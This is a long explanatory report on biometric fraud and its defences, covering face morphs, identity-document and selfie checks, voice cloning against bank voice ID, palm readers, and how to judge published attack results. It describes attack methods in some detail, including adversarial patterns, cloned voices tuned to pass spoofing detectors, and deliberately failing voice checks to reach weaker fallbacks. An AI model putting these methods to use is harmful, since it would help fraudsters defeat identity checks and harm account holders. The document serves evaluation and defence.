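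Differential detection also uses a second photograph that the authority trusts, such as one taken at the gate. In the example above, the morph's template was (4, −1, 3). If the user is at the gate, software can subtract the user's template, (2, 1, 2), to get (2, −2, 1), which is exactly the stranger's template. A passport photograph that isn't a morph leaves a much smaller difference. The user's second picture in the first example gave (2, 2, 1), and subtracting (2, 1, 2) leaves (0, 1, −1), which has a length of 1.4, compared with 3 for the stranger's template.

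In practice, detection software doesn't know the proportions in which the faces were blended. Because a passport photograph may be many years old, the software has to distinguish a second person's features from ordinary ageing. Differential detection at a gate also happens after the state has issued the passport. An office that can take a trusted photograph of the applicant for comparison could usually avoid the problem by putting that photograph in the passport.

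NIST now also tests whether software can recover pictures of the original people from a morph, according to its *FATE MORPH* results page. The latest report there, dated 9 January 2026, added one detector, from the company secunet. NIST also adds new kinds of morph as they emerge, including two made with diffusion models, the type of generative model behind many image tools. A detector's past score may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will detect newer kinds of morph.

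Ngan and Grother (2025) say in *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations* that some detectors are now accurate enough to be useful in operation. Their guidance covers both detecting and investigating suspicious photographs, and the investigation will take most of the work. Suppose a passport office receives a million applications, 100 of them with morphs, and its detector catches 80% of morphs and flags 1% of genuine photographs. It finds 80 morphs and raises about 10,000 false alarms, or 125 for each morph found. That many false alarms would be unworkable at a till, but a passport office has days to decide and can ask each flagged applicant to come in for a new photograph.

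An office buying a detector should ask for both error rates on morphs made with programs the vendor did not use in training. The office can also search its existing records for matches to the submitted photograph. An ordinary photograph should closely match one person, whereas a morph may match two, provided the second person is in the database.

### How well products check documents and selfies

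The 2025 DHS rally tested seven products that judge whether an identity document is genuine. The genuine documents came from Maryland and California, and a laboratory at Homeland Security Investigations helped supply fraudulent ones. Six of the seven missed DHS's minimum threshold for accepting genuine documents, for stopping fraudulent ones, or for both, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

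The best product met the goal for stopping fraudulent documents and the threshold for accepting genuine ones. Another refused only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. A third refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones, so a fraudulent document was over three times as likely to pass as a genuine one.

Selfie matching went better, with five of the 16 products meeting the DHS goals and ten meeting the thresholds, although demographically similar impostors raised the false match rate sharply. But a good matcher can't make up for a poor document check, because it will match a forger's selfie to a false licence that carries his own portrait.

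### Choosing safeguards at enrolment

The table shows what three safeguards do against the frauds described above, assuming each works as intended.

| Fraud | Bank reads the document's chip | Issuer takes the photograph | Applicant appears in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered portrait in a picture of a document | Stops it | No effect | Staff can inspect the document itself |
| Altered selfie or live face swap | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
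| Morph in a genuine passport | No effect | Stops it in new passports | Little effect if the applicant brings the photograph |

Reading the passport chip is the most direct defence against the altered documents in the Netherlands and Hong Kong. Most recent phones can read the chip by short-range radio. The bank then checks the state's signature, and the check fails if anyone has changed the portrait stored on the chip. The bank must also compare the selfie with that portrait, because an altered page would still work if the app matched the selfie against a picture of the printed page. A copied chip would also carry a valid signature, so the app should use the anti-copying check that many passports support, in which the chip proves that it holds a secret key.

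Hong Kong's government identity app, iAM Smart, can read an identity card's chip and compare the data with Immigration Department records in real time. The banking regulator plans to start testing this with banks in 2026, beginning with accounts opened remotely. The app had more than 4.5 million registered users by the end of May 2026, but registration is voluntary, so banks will presumably keep another way for people who haven't registered to open accounts. That alternative will need stricter checks or lower limits.

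Ngan and Grother advise that trusted photo capture can significantly reduce the threat from morphs. The office takes the picture itself, so the applicant never has a file to alter. Where passports last ten years, a country that made the change today would still have passports with submitted photographs in use until 2036, so gates need differential detection in the meantime.

An in-person visit stops face swaps and injected video, and lets staff feel and tilt the document. It costs more, excludes people who live far from a branch, and works only if staff check carefully. The Hong Kong legislator's question cited reports of fraudsters opening accounts in person as well as online. A bank could reserve visits for applicants whose document has no readable chip or whose automated checks gave doubtful results.

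Banks can also look for one person behind many applications. If a fraudster blends his face equally with those of two unrelated victims, separately, the two templates have a similarity of about 0.50, because half of each comes from him. Unrelated applicants would score near 0. Comparing each new selfie with other recent ones might therefore have linked many of the 47 Dutch accounts, if privacy law allowed it. At a false match rate of 0.1%, searching 10,000 recent applicants would produce about ten false matches each time, so the bank should set a stricter threshold or look only at matches that share something else, such as a device or the room in the background.

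Limits on new accounts reduce the damage from false identities that get through. They should cover money coming in as well as going out, since the Dutch accounts were useful mainly for receiving other people's money and withdrawing it as cash. With a ceiling of €500 each in the first month, 47 accounts could take in at most €23,500, compared with €470,000 if the ceiling were €10,000. The bank can raise the limit once the customer has presented a chip or visited a branch, but a month of successful logins with the same face is not enough.

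## Testing voice and palm systems

Some banks check callers' identities by comparing their voices with earlier recordings, since callers can't show a passport or look into a camera. Some shops have compared customers' palms with earlier scans to identify them. Researchers have tested voice checks for years, though rarely inside the banks that use them. There is far less independent evidence about palm readers.

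### How a telephone check works

According to Halifax's *Voice ID* page, customers of the British bank first prove who they are in the usual way, then repeat "My voice is my password" several times. The system needs at least three strong recordings to compute a template. On later calls, customers enter their account details and repeat the phrase, and the system compares the new template with the stored one.

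As with faces, the matcher should accept a good copy. University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* explains that attackers learned to clone a voice from as little as five minutes of audio, and that developers responded with "spoofing countermeasures". These are the equivalent of presentation attack detection (PAD) for speech. They look for traces of synthesis, such as unnaturally smooth pitch or a faint buzz. A call must then pass two tests:

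accept if speaker score ≥ t₁ and human-speech score ≥ t₂

Suppose the thresholds t₁ and t₂ are 0.60 and 0.50. An ordinary impostor who scores 0.20 on the first test and 0.90 on the second is rejected by the first. A cloned voice that scores 0.80 and 0.30 is rejected by the second. If the attacker alters the clone so that it scores 0.75 and 0.55, it passes both tests, even though it sounds slightly less like the victim.

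### Replay, cloning and altered speech

In a replay attack, the attacker plays a recording of the victim. A detector trained on synthetic speech may miss the attack because the speech is human. Other detectors check for the sound of a loudspeaker or a second room's echo, but those traces are absent if the attacker feeds the recording straight into the call. Asking for random words defeats most recordings. Halifax and the US broker Charles Schwab (*Schwab voice ID Service*) instead ask for a fixed sentence, so one good recording of it could work repeatedly. Such a recording is harder to get, however, because few people say that sentence outside these calls.

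Asking a speaker to say random words does little to stop voice cloning. Text-to-speech software can read any typed sentence in the victim's voice, and voice conversion changes the attacker's speech into the victim's voice in real time. Similarly, asking for a random head turn doesn't stop a live face swap.

In the third attack, the attacker starts with a cloned voice and computes small changes that make the detector classify it as human. The altered audio, called an adversarial example, must still match the victim's voice.

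Traditional telephone lines carry 8,000 samples a second, so they can't represent frequencies above 4,000 Hz. If a cloning program leaves its clearest traces at 6,000 Hz, they never reach the bank. Compression on mobile calls removes more detail and adds distortion, which can make a real caller sound artificial.

The phone line also erases an attacker's changes above 4,000 Hz and can scramble faint ones below it. But an attacker who expects this can keep to the frequencies that survive and design changes that work on average across many simulated lines, as researchers do with lighting for printed patterns. A bank should test with real calls over landlines, mobiles and internet connections, because an attack that fails on one may work on another.

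### Kassis and Hengartner's attack

In February 2023 a reporter for Vice got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a free AI-generated recording of his voice, according to IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI generated voice recording* (2023). The same year, Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, described what they called the first practical attack on spoofing countermeasures. They targeted systems that combined a speaker matcher with a countermeasure, and crafted speech to get past the countermeasure while still passing as the victim.

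GlobalSpec's *Waterloo team breaks voice authentication within six tries* reports that a single four-second attack on Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, succeeded 10% of the time, and that the rate rose to over 40% in under 30 seconds. Against less sophisticated systems, the success rate reached almost 99% after six attempts.

Five independent tries at 10% would give a 41% chance of success, so repetition alone would roughly account for the second Amazon figure. For the weaker systems, a 99% success rate over six independent tries implies about 54% per try. Limiting attackers to three tries would therefore help most where the detector is already fairly good, cutting their chance of success to 27% against Amazon's system but only to 90% against the others.

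The group's earlier *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) described black-box attacks, which do not require access to the bank's model, on both smartphone apps and phone conversations. These results are now out of date for particular products. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Connect's voice check in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. Voice cloning and some detectors have improved since 2023, so a bank needs new tests of its own system.

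### ASVspoof 5 and later work

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for comparing detectors of fake speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes how the challenge data moved from early statistical synthesis in 2015 to more realistic replay in 2019 and neural deepfakes in 2021. The latest edition, ASVspoof 5, has more than a million recordings.

*Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) describes a training set with 400 speakers and eight attack methods. The evaluation set has 737 other speakers, 16 attack methods and 680,774 recordings, of which 542,086 are fake. Because the evaluation speakers are new, a detector can't score well by memorising voices from training.

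*Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) lists text-to-speech, voice conversion and adversarial attacks among those in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation. The organisers also compressed real and fake speech in various ways to imitate transmission and storage, which makes ASVspoof 5 a better guide to telephone calls than clean studio recordings would be. The listed attacks do not include replay, so a bank needs to test for it separately.

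The survey also notes that the recordings are all in English, that crowdsourcing makes some labels and origins uncertain, and that the partly undisclosed attack methods are hard to reproduce. About 80% of the evaluation recordings are fake, whereas nearly all calls to a bank are genuine. A vendor's overall accuracy on this collection is therefore a poor guide to how many genuine callers the detector would refuse.

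One track of the challenge scores the detector alone, and another scores the detector and matcher together. A bank needs the combined score. Suppose the detector passes 10% of clones and the matcher accepts 80%. The whole system accepts 8% if the two decisions are independent, but 10% if every clone that passes the detector also passes the matcher. The 2025 paper trains the two components jointly for this reason. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*, another 2025 paper, describes a black-box attack on both, so vendors should test against attacks newer than Kassis and Hengartner's.

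### Which banks still accept a voice

In 2019 at least seven British banking brands used voice checks: Bank of Scotland, Barclays, First Direct, HSBC, Halifax, Lloyds and Santander. Schraer (2019), in *Santander launches voice recognition security checks*, also reported Santander's claim that a recording would not fool its system.

Halifax still offered Voice ID in August 2026. Its automated service lets callers transfer money, pay bills and order a replacement card or PIN, so a false acceptance could be costly. The Financial Ombudsman Service's early 2026 decision on a customer's complaint, *DRN-5929733*, describes Voice ID as part of first direct's fraud prevention. In the United States, Charles Schwab, Fidelity and Vanguard were still advertising voice checks in mid-2026. Wells Fargo told KQED, for *Why does my bank want my voice to login*, that a voice alone never grants access.

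The public withdrawals are mostly by suppliers. Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, reports that Google removed its speaker recognition product from its website two months after Amazon announced its withdrawal. Matt Smallman, a consultant Mitchell interviewed, said the two companies' products lacked the synthetic speech detection that top banks need, and that the risk to their reputations made leaving easier. But Microsoft has since announced voice authentication for its *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) product, with general release on 15 September 2026.

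It is harder to tell which banks have dropped voice authentication, because a bank can stop using it without an announcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2025 that he was terrified that some financial institutions apparently still accepted voiceprints, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has 'Defeated' Bank Voice ID Protections*. OpenAI had built a voice-cloning tool and had already urged businesses to phase out voice authentication.

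NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of SP 800-63B-4, gives the clearest official position: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The rule does not bind private banks. For the biometrics it allows, NIST requires a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone, and a non-biometric alternative. A bank that keeps using voice recognition could adopt both requirements.

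Some reassurances to customers confuse the stored voice print with the voice itself. Fidelity says that a customer's voice print cannot be duplicated or used elsewhere. Even if that is true, an attacker with a clone of the voice doesn't need the voice print. The ombudsman's decision says that Voice ID "cannot be guessed or imitated", which the 2023 results contradict. The ombudsman was deciding whether the bank had treated a customer fairly and did not test the system.

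### Bad lines and fallback checks

A poor line can exclude honest callers. In the same decision, the customer failed Voice ID on a call with bad reception. He blamed his regional accent, but the ombudsman thought the audio quality might have been the cause. In a separate case, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6199715*, a crackling landline may have stopped Santander's system from recognising a customer who had used it a month earlier. Santander later switched her to a security code.

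An attacker can exploit these alternatives by failing the voice check on purpose. First direct's call handler asked questions after the failure, and a fraudster with stolen personal details might be able to answer them. A test should therefore continue after a refusal and record whether the caller eventually gets in.

Santander's procedure for the customer's transfers was stronger because an adviser rang her back on her registered number. A cloned voice doesn't help an attacker receive that call, although someone who has taken over the number could still answer it.

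### When a clone deceives a person

Many voice-cloning frauds involve no voice check. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, head of Fideuram's parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026), the sender asked for urgent transfers to save a deal abroad.

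A caller using a senior lawyer's cloned voice then confirmed the request, and Molesini told the finance department to pay, according to Reuters' sources cited in Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice*. The fraudsters obtained €95 million. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that about €36 million is still missing. Gulf News reports that roughly €53 million was recovered, which leaves about €6 million unexplained.

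The clone deceived the chairman, who then gave his staff a genuine instruction. A better speaker matcher would not have helped, because no system compared the lawyer's voice with a template. Calling the lawyer and Messina back on known numbers could have exposed the fraud, as could a rule that no executive, however senior, can authorise such transfers alone.

Other cases are harder to classify. In The Independent's *Criminals using AI to clone voices and set up direct debits*, Britain's National Trading Standards warns that criminals make fake survey calls to collect personal details, then use cloned voices to fake consent to payments. A recording of someone agreeing is not a voice check, and the agency does not mention any comparison with an enrolled voice. A bank investigating such a fraud should establish whether software accepted the voice, an employee believed it, or nobody checked it.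 The case would count towards a voice system's spoof acceptance rate (SAR) only if software accepted the voice.

### How palm readers see a hand

Palm readers can use the pattern on the skin's surface, the pattern of veins beneath it, or both. The surface has creases and fine ridges, like a large fingerprint. Veins close to the skin appear as dark lines under near-infrared light because blood absorbs more of it than the surrounding tissue does. The reader turns the patterns it uses into a template.

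A photograph of a palm copies the surface but not the veins, because ordinary phone cameras filter out most infrared. Vein patterns are therefore harder to steal than faces, which people post online. But at a hacker conference in Germany in December 2018, Jan Krissler and Julian Albrecht showed that a wax hand carrying a copy of someone's vein pattern could fool commercial vein readers. Their demonstration is weak evidence about how often newer readers would accept such a hand, especially readers that also check the surface.

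### What Amazon disclosed

Amazon One, a palm reader for payment and entry, combined both patterns with liveness detection. Amazon said it had tested the reader with more than 1,000 silicone and 3D-printed palms, and that the reader rejected them.

If those were 1,000 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate would be 0.3%. If the fakes copied only ten people's hands and success depended entirely on whose hand it was, the bound would be 26%. Amazon's account doesn't include the number of people, the results for each material, or whether the fakes contained vein patterns. A silicone palm with no veins might fail because it doesn't match, and that failure wouldn't show whether liveness detection works.

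Amazon also reported no false positives after millions of uses among hundreds of thousands of enrolled identities. Most of those uses were presumably by enrolled customers, whose own records would normally match best, so the result is weak evidence of how often the system would falsely match a stranger. With 300,000 palms enrolled, limiting a stranger's chance of a match to 1 in 10,000 would require a false match rate of about one in 3 billion per comparison.

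The company argued that it could delete a palm signature and generate a new one. That helps if someone steals the signature, but an artificial hand that copies the real palm could still match the new one.

Enrolment through Amazon's app raised a separate risk. Customers could sign up by logging in to their Amazon account and photographing a palm, so someone who had taken over an account might have been able to enrol their own hand. Tests with silicone palms would not detect this. An ordinary phone photograph also contains little vein detail, so the first match at a reader probably relied mostly on the palm's surface. Testers of a similar service should test the first visit separately from later ones.

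Amazon announced that it would end its Amazon One palm ID service at shops and other retail businesses on 3 June 2026, citing limited adoption, according to GeekWire's *Amazon is ending its palm ID system for retail*. It promised to delete customers' data afterwards. Chain Store Age's *Amazon discontinuing Amazon One palm payment at retailers in June* adds that healthcare sites were exempt until further notice. Amazon gave a commercial reason, so the closure isn't evidence that anyone had defeated the palm reader.

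### Palm payment in China and what to test

Tencent launched palm payment for WeChat in China in 2023. There is little independent evidence of how many shops now use it or how well its readers resist artificial hands. A merchant should treat this resistance as unproven until the operator supplies test results for the reader it is selling.

Biometrics Security iTC, a group that writes security requirements for biometric products, told NIST that it had a public collection of presentation attack detection (PAD) tests for veins, faces, eyes and fingerprints. At the time, these tests covered only basic attacks, and the group was starting work on harder ones. NIST's PAD rules mention faces, irises and fingerprints but not palms.

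A useful palm test would include some fakes that copy the palm's surface, some that copy its veins and some that copy both, made from several materials. As in face and fingerprint tests, testers should first confirm that each fake matches the victim, and report how they obtained the likeness. For palms, they should check the match with liveness detection switched off.

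## Judging what a laboratory result says about an installed system

Researchers have tested face recognition far more often than palm readers. Few of their papers measure how often an attacker would get through a particular door or into a particular account, which is what an operator needs to know. Seven questions help a reader judge how far a published percentage applies to an installed system.

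| Question | What to check |
|---|---|
| Which part of the chain did the researchers test? | The matcher alone, the detector alone, or a whole device with its own camera |
| Which model did they attack? | A published network, a commercial online service or a product on sale, and at what threshold |
| How many people took part? | Attackers and victims, not photographs or video frames |
| What did the attacker know? | Whether the researchers tuned the attack on the same model they tested it on |
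| How many tries did each attacker get? | Whether the result is for the first try, the average or the best |
| What counted as success? | Acceptance as a chosen victim, acceptance as anyone, or a failure to recognise the attacker |
| Did the researchers report failures? | Results for each person, and a control without the pattern |

The answers are usually in the methods section or in the notes under the tables, and seldom in the abstract.

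### Which part of the chain

Cao and colleagues answer the first question better than most. They report success rates for AdvColor, their attack with coloured light on printed portraits, against both the presentation attack detection (PAD) model (over 96%) and the whole chain (88%), using the physical set-up that worked best. They also tried 500 photographs with random colours of light on two commercial anti-spoofing services, which accepted only 10.6% and 3.2% of them. This test understates the attack, because random colours are weaker than colours found by a search. Still, the researchers measured the 96% on a different detector, so customers of either service can't assume that it applies to theirs.

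Other researchers leave out a stage of the system. In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) projected patterns onto faces and report that nearly 100% of the attackers matched their targets, but their test had no liveness check. Only five of the ten "attackers" were living people. The others were head moulds or masks made of plastic, gypsum, resin or silicone, which a liveness check is supposed to reject. The result therefore applies to matchers, not to systems that also check for liveness.

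Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested the Ghost Attack, which uses glass to reflect a victim's face into the camera's view, against three detectors meant to reject fake faces. However, they used portraits on a laptop screen in place of live people. A face on a screen is one of the simplest fakes, so a good detector should have rejected the portraits even without the reflection. The three detectors accepted 90% to 95% of them. With the reflection at full strength, they accepted 80% to 95%, and two of the three accepted fewer than before. The experiment shows that these detectors miss faces on screens, but not whether a reflection would help a live attacker get past a detector that works.

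Fitzsimmons and Czajka chose screens because they make the test easier to repeat, and they expect that live volunteers would give the same results. That may be true of the matchers, but for the detectors it is an assumption. A test with a few dozen volunteers would show whether it is correct.

### Whose model, and what the attacker knew

An attack that succeeds almost every time on the network used to compute it can fail almost every time on a commercial one. Yang and colleagues computed glasses-shaped patterns for 400 attacker-victim pairs on ArcFace, a published network, then tried the same digital pictures on a commercial face comparison service.

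| Pattern | Success on ArcFace | Success on the commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 95% | 4% |
| Flat, averaged over simulated conditions | 99% | 16% |
| Three-dimensional | 97% | 54% |

The three methods have similar values in the middle column but differ by a factor of 14 in the last column. An operator who read a paper reporting only the white-box result could not tell a serious threat from a negligible one.

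The term "black-box" also needs checking. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* uses it for GaP, a grey patch worn on the forehead to avoid recognition. The researchers searched for the pattern using only similarity scores, which they got from their own copy of ArcFace. The paper gives the number of queries as about 10,000 in one place and 20,000 in another. The researchers then tested the worn patch on ArcFace and on FaceNet, which had not been used in the search, but not on any commercial product. A door reader that only unlocks the door or keeps it locked gives an attacker no scores, so he would have to develop the pattern on a public network and hope that it also worked on the reader.

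### From digital picture to camera

According to *Face De-Identification*, patterns designed without modelling the camera are much less successful once a real camera captures them. Jiang and colleagues, who projected their patterns, tried to reduce this loss by allowing for the projector's low resolution and poor colours. On average, similarity scores were only 14% lower with the projected patterns than with the digital ones.

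That is a fall in scores, and its effect on the success rate depends on the threshold. A 14% drop would reduce a digital score of 0.47 to 0.40. The attack would still succeed at the threshold of 0.28 that the researchers used for ArcFace, but it would fail at 0.41. Rahimi and colleagues measured a false match rate of about 1% at 0.28 and 0.1% at 0.41, and NIST's limit is stricter than either.

In the paper's own tests, the researchers computed patterns on FaceNet and projected them onto living people, and the average score on ArcFace was 0.46. This is well above a threshold of 0.28 but only just above one of 0.41, so an operator using the higher threshold would probably have refused many of those attempts.

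Jiang and colleagues also sent one photograph of each of the ten attackers to three commercial services, which returned average confidence scores of about 70%, 81% and 46%. Each company has its own scale, and the paper gives no acceptance thresholds, so the averages don't show whether any service would have accepted even one attacker.

### What counted as a success

Jiang and colleagues took three photographs of each projected face and kept the best score. If a single photograph had a 50% chance of matching, the best of three would match 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³), assuming the photographs were independent. Keeping the best score is reasonable for a reader that allows three tries, but it overstates the chance of getting in on the first try.

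A dodging rate per video frame can greatly overstate the chance of walking past a camera unnoticed. In the GaP trial, ten people wearing the patch walked towards a camera. In the indoor videos, with one of two public photograph collections as the database, ArcFace misidentified them in 63% of frames and FaceNet in 92%. A watchlist camera might examine ten frames of each passer-by and raise an alarm if any one matches. If the frames were independent, it would still catch the wearer 99% of the time with ArcFace (1 − 0.63^10) and 57% of the time with FaceNet. The real figures would be lower because consecutive frames resemble each other.

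According to the paper's limitations section, the trial took place indoors, but the results table also includes outdoor videos, with slightly higher rates. Until the researchers explain this discrepancy, readers should rely on the indoor figures.

GaP's digital tests include two useful controls, a plain grey rectangle and a piece of another person's forehead. The table shows how often each stopped the network from recognising the wearer in one of the photograph collections.

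| On the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 2% | 16% |
| Another person's forehead | 6% | 68% |
| GaP | 81% | 86% |

On ArcFace, nearly all the effect came from the computed pattern. On FaceNet, a stranger's forehead worked almost as well, so the high figures there are due more to FaceNet than to GaP. The results for worn patches include no such control.

*From Pixels to Reality* tests a more realistic target, a commercial face recognition camera. Five volunteers held a phone near their mouths, displaying patterns from an attack called DiPA. Each volunteer tried five patterns five times, for a total of 125 attempts with each of the attack's two versions. The camera failed to identify the right person in 56% of attempts with one version and 48% with the other, compared with 24% to 28% for older methods. The researchers say that a black, white or random screen did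 not have this effect, though they give no counts. They reported their findings to the manufacturer but did not test its own defences.

This was purely a dodging attack, which at an office door would lock out the employee who used it. The definition of success covers any output other than the right name, so it doesn't separate a refusal from a match with a different employee. Such a match would open the door, so an access control operator would want to know whether any occurred.

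The Ghost Attack shows that the acceptance rate can depend heavily on whether frames or videos are counted. At a false match rate of 1%, ArcFace accepted 14% of frames, but 81% of the videos contained at least one accepted frame. Neither figure measures impersonation of the intended victim, because almost all the accepted frames matched a third person, who was neither on the laptop nor in the reflection, and none matched the victim. Across the five networks, the share of frames that matched the victim ranged from 0% to 7.3%.

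Matches with a third person would matter at a door system that compares each face with everyone enrolled, but much of the 81% may come from the loose threshold. The study had 100 people. At a false match rate of 1%, a face compared with 98 others would match at least one of them by chance 63% of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

### The 19 phones that RealAI unlocked

The best-known attack on real products is also one of the least documented. *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) reports that RealAI, a Chinese team that came out of Tsinghua University, used printed glasses to unlock 19 Android phones within 15 minutes, but could not unlock an iPhone 11. The Android phones came from the five largest Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to flagships. RealAI also passed the face checks of some government and financial apps, and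 opened a bank account online in the phone owner's name.

Kang doesn't name the phones or apps, or say how many tries each one took. If the 15 minutes covered all 19 phones, each took 47 seconds on average, which leaves time for only a few tries. If 15 minutes was the limit for each phone, the testers could have made many more. According to BestHub's *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, a republished summary, the testers enrolled the same face on every phone, so the result covers 19 phones but only one victim. Gonzalez and Moles found that a phone may open reliably to one person's picture and never to another's, so the rate of 19 out of 20 doesn't measure how many owners were at risk.

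The accounts also differ on what was on the glasses. Kang describes an interference pattern that an algorithm generated from a photograph of the victim. BestHub's *How Tsinghua Researchers Unlocked 19 Chinese Smartphones in 15 Minutes*, another republished article, says that the researchers printed the victim's face, especially the eyes, and put it on the glasses.

A plain print of someone's eyes would be an ordinary fake covering part of a live face. It might fool a detector better than a full photograph, because the rest of the face is real skin with real depth. Training a matcher to resist computed patterns might do nothing to stop it.

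Later work suggests that RealAI's glasses could have combined a likeness of the victim with a computed pattern. Yang and colleagues, some of whom worked at RealAI, compared starting points for computing their three-dimensional patterns. Patterns that started from the attacker's own features fooled a commercial service 42% of the time, compared with 85% for those that started from the victim's. Both kinds always fooled the network used to compute them. Likeness to the victim therefore seems to help most when the attacker doesn't have the target's model.

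Their comparison doesn't include a test of the victim's features without any computation, so it can't show how much the algorithm adds. To settle the question for RealAI, someone could print the victim's eyes from an ordinary photograph, put them on the same glasses and try the same phones. A full printed portrait should be the second control, since one fooled most of the phone models that Which? tested and might also have unlocked some of RealAI's 19 phones.

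The report is good evidence that many Android phones were easy to unlock in 2021, but weak evidence that they were vulnerable to adversarial patterns in particular.

### Tests on whole phones and door systems

Yang and colleagues provide much of what the RealAI report lacks. They printed three-dimensional pieces to cover the eyes and nose, and volunteers wore them in 50 attacker-victim pairs. The targets included four commercial anti-spoofing services, two popular phones and two access control systems. The phones and access control systems, which the researchers call S-1 to S-4, have multiple sensors. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which assume that the pairs are independent.

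| Target | Pairs accepted | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four anti-spoofing services | 41 to 48 of 50 | 69% to 100% |
| S-1 | 23 of 50 | 32% to 61% |
| S-2 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| S-3 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| S-4 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Of the experiments discussed here, this one gives the strongest evidence that a worn adversarial object can defeat an installed system. Each device used its own camera, detector and matcher, and the attackers didn't have its model. The researchers chose the ten pairs for the three smaller tests at random, which makes it less likely that they picked easy victims.

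The researchers withheld the manufacturers' names, so an owner can't find out whether a particular reader was tested. With only ten pairs, the attack's true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65% even on the most resistant device. The counts also don't show how many tries each pair needed, which an operator would want to know. The finished pieces started from the victim's features, so some of their effect may have come from acting as partial masks. Testing a printed piece with the victim's features but no adversarial computation would show how much.

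Why an attack succeeded matters less to an operator than how often it did. A product that accepts a third of such attackers needs a better detector or a second check, whether the object resembled the target or carried a pattern computed to fool the matcher. A vendor deciding how to retrain its matcher needs the missing control to tell these causes apart.

### Why success rates don't simply multiply

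An attacker at a door has to pass every stage. With one detector and one matcher, the chance of passing both is:

P(both) = P(passes detector) × P(matches, if it passed the detector)

A paper about matchers usually reports the share of all attempts that match. That equals the second term only if passing the detector makes a match neither more nor less likely. If a reader knows only the two separate rates, a and b, the combined rate can lie anywhere within these limits:

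max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

Suppose 50 of 100 attempts pass the detector and 50 match. Multiplying the two rates gives 25 successes, but the actual number could be anything from 0 to 50, depending on how many attempts do both. When both rates are 90%, the success rate must be between 80% and 90%, so the product, 81%, is off by at most 9 percentage points.

Some conditions help an attacker at both stages. A sharp, well-lit photograph at a good angle is more likely to pass the detector and more likely to match, so multiplying the two stages' success rates underestimates the attacker's overall chance of success. Other changes help at one stage and hurt at the other. A brighter reflection in the Ghost Attack puts more of the victim's face into the picture, but one detector's pass rate fell from 90% to 80% when the reflection was at full strength.

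An attacker can also make both stages fail on the same input. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) points out that anti-spoofing models can catch many adversarial examples that fool a matcher on its own, and proposes attacking both models together. An attacker who does this keeps only patterns that pass both stages, so multiplying the rates from two separate papers would underestimate how often the attack succeeds.

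How to combine two rates, such as the 96% and 88% for AdvColor, depends on which attempts the second rate covers. Cao and colleagues define their overall rate as a conditional ratio, which counts successes only among attempts that met an earlier condition. If a paper's second rate covers only attempts that passed the detector, multiplying is correct, and 96% and 88% would give 84%. If it covers all attempts, multiplying would count the detector's refusals twice.

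Yang and colleagues' results show why it is worth testing the whole device. The anti-spoofing services passed 82% to 96% of the pairs, while the phones and access control systems accepted 30% to 70%, so anyone who used the services' figures to estimate the risk at a door would have greatly overestimated it. The gap doesn't measure the effect of adding a matcher, because these were different products and the services received photographs instead of using their own sensors.

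### Whether defences keep their scores elsewhere

Laboratory results can also overstate how well a defence works, because a detector may do well on the cameras and people in its training data but badly once installed in a lobby. Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, measured this with four public collections of real and fake faces. They trained their detector on some collections and tested it on one not used in training.

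The table shows their results and those of three earlier detectors on the same unseen collection. The error rate is the average of the share of fakes accepted and the share of real people rejected.

| Detector | Trained on three collections | Trained on two |
|---|---|---|
| SSAN-R | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| IADG | 8.7% | 24.1% |
| GAC-FAS | 8.2% | 16.9% |
| Feng and colleagues' detector | 4.5% | 8.3% |

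Removing one collection from the training data roughly doubled the error rate of the two best detectors and tripled that of the worst. A buyer should therefore ask how many cameras, places and kinds of fake the vendor trained on. Feng and colleagues also list larger models for comparison, which learn from text as well. These had average error rates of 1.3% to 3.0% when trained on three collections, but they can be too slow or need too much computing power for a small device.

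Even these figures are probably optimistic for an installed product. Feng and colleagues set the threshold on the test collection itself, at the point where the two error rates were equal. An operator can't do that without a labelled set of attacks from their own site.

Suppose real people score about 0.80 on the vendor's camera and fakes about 0.30, and the vendor sets the threshold at 0.60. On the operator's camera, every score is 0.25 lower. The detector still separates the two groups perfectly, so a researcher who moved the threshold to 0.30 would report no errors. But the operator's reader, still set at 0.60, refuses nearly everyone.

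The four collections contain printed photographs and screens, so they don't show how the detectors would handle masks or computed patterns. Lighting is also a problem. Howard and colleagues found that only one of nine commercial systems remained usable in low light.

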